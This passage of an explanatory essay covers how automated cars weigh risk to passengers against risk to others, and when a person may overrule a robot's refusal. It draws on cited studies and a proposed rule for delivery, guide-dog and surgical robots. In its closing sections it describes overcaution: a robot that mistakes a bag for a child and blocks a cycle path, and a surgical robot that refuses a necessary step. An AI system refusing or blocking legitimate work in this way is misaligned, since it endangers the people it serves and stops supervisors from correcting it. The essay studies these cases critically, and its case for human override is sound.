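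Those percentages have different starting points, so they can't show by themselves that the total fell. If the car's risk were 100 and everyone else's added up to 20, an 8% rise for the car would outweigh even a 22% fall for the others. But Tolksdorf and colleagues also report the combined risk, which was equal or lower with the balanced version.

The altruistic version, which ignored the risk to its own passenger, had the highest combined risk of the three. It exposed the car to much more danger than the balanced version did, without making others consistently safer.

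Again, the other vehicles didn't react, and the researchers chose the levels of uncertainty by hand. The situations involved T-junctions, merging lanes and a US highway, so they offer little evidence about pedestrians. Together, the three studies suggest that cars can often protect outsiders without making passengers much worse off, but none tested this on a road.

Geisslinger and colleagues also leave open who should choose the weights. They want a social consensus but also consider letting users choose. Tolksdorf and colleagues cite an objection by Kirchmair and Paulo that Geisslinger's principles can directly oppose each other in some situations, and then the weights determine the outcome. A passenger who selected a more selfish setting would create risk for others in a way that an ordinary passenger doesn't.

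Regulators could set a minimum standard that lets companies balance risks however they like, as long as pedestrians and cyclists are at least as safe as they are around human drivers. Koopman and Widen cite a European Commission expert group, which recommended in 2020 that no category of road user should face more harm than before, even if total harm falls. They also quote the researcher Noah Goodall, who doubts that people would accept automated cars that killed 1,000 fewer occupants but 100 more pedestrians.

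### When may a person overrule the machine?

Sometimes the machine refuses to do something dangerous and a person wants to insist. *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* proposes that the answer should depend on who or what is in danger. The last column applies the rule to the delivery robots:

| What is in danger | May the user overrule the refusal? | Delivery robot |
|---|---|---|
| The user | Yes | The loader makes the robot open its lid although her fingers are close to the hinge |
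| The environment, including other people | No | The supervisor can't make the robot cross in front of a cyclist |
| The machine | In an emergency | The supervisor makes the robot drop off a high kerb to clear the way for an ambulance |

The difference exists because the loader can consent to a risk to her own fingers, but the cyclist has no chance to accept or refuse the supervisor's decision. The machine must also explain its refusal, and a user who overrules it must have the authority to do so and accept liability for the result.

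"User" has to mean the individual who gives the order, not the whole team. If the robot refuses to move because the loader is reaching under it, the supervisor shouldn't be able to overrule it, even though the risk is internal. The loader hasn't agreed to the risk, and the supervisor is in no danger. So whether a risk is internal or external isn't enough to determine who may overrule a machine.

Users also have to understand the risk. In one of the paper's examples, a blind person tells a robot guide dog to cross the road, but it refuses because a driver is running a red light. The general rule would let her insist, since she is the one in danger, but the paper makes an exception here. The exception is sensible when there is no time to explain, because she can't accept the risk of being hit if she doesn't know that a car is coming.

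The ban on overruling a machine that is trying to protect others causes problems when the machine is wrong. If a robot mistakes a plastic bag for a child and stops across a cycle path, it becomes a hazard to cyclists, as robotaxis have been to fire engines. The supervisor should be able to tell the robot that the object is a bag. Correcting a factual mistake is different from ordering the robot to move when a child is there, although software can't easily check whether a supervisor is being honest or has looked carefully.

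The rule is hardest to apply in surgery. *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* gives the example of a medical robot that refuses a risky approach the surgeon considers necessary, and treats this as a question of the user's safety. But the surgeon is the user, and the patient bears the risk. The surgeon can risk the patient's life if she counts as part of the user's side, but can never overrule the robot, even to save her, if she counts as part of the environment.

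Refusing can also be the more dangerous choice. Say the patient is bleeding heavily, and the robot refuses to close the artery quickly because doing so has a 10% chance of killing her. If she has a 30% chance of bleeding to death while the surgeon looks for another way, she would presumably want the surgeon to insist.

Before the patient is given the anaesthetic, the surgeon could explain that the robot may refuse a risky step and ask whether she would want it overruled in an emergency. The surgeon could then overrule the robot within the limits she had agreed to, and the hospital could check the robot's records afterwards to see whether the surgeon had kept to them.
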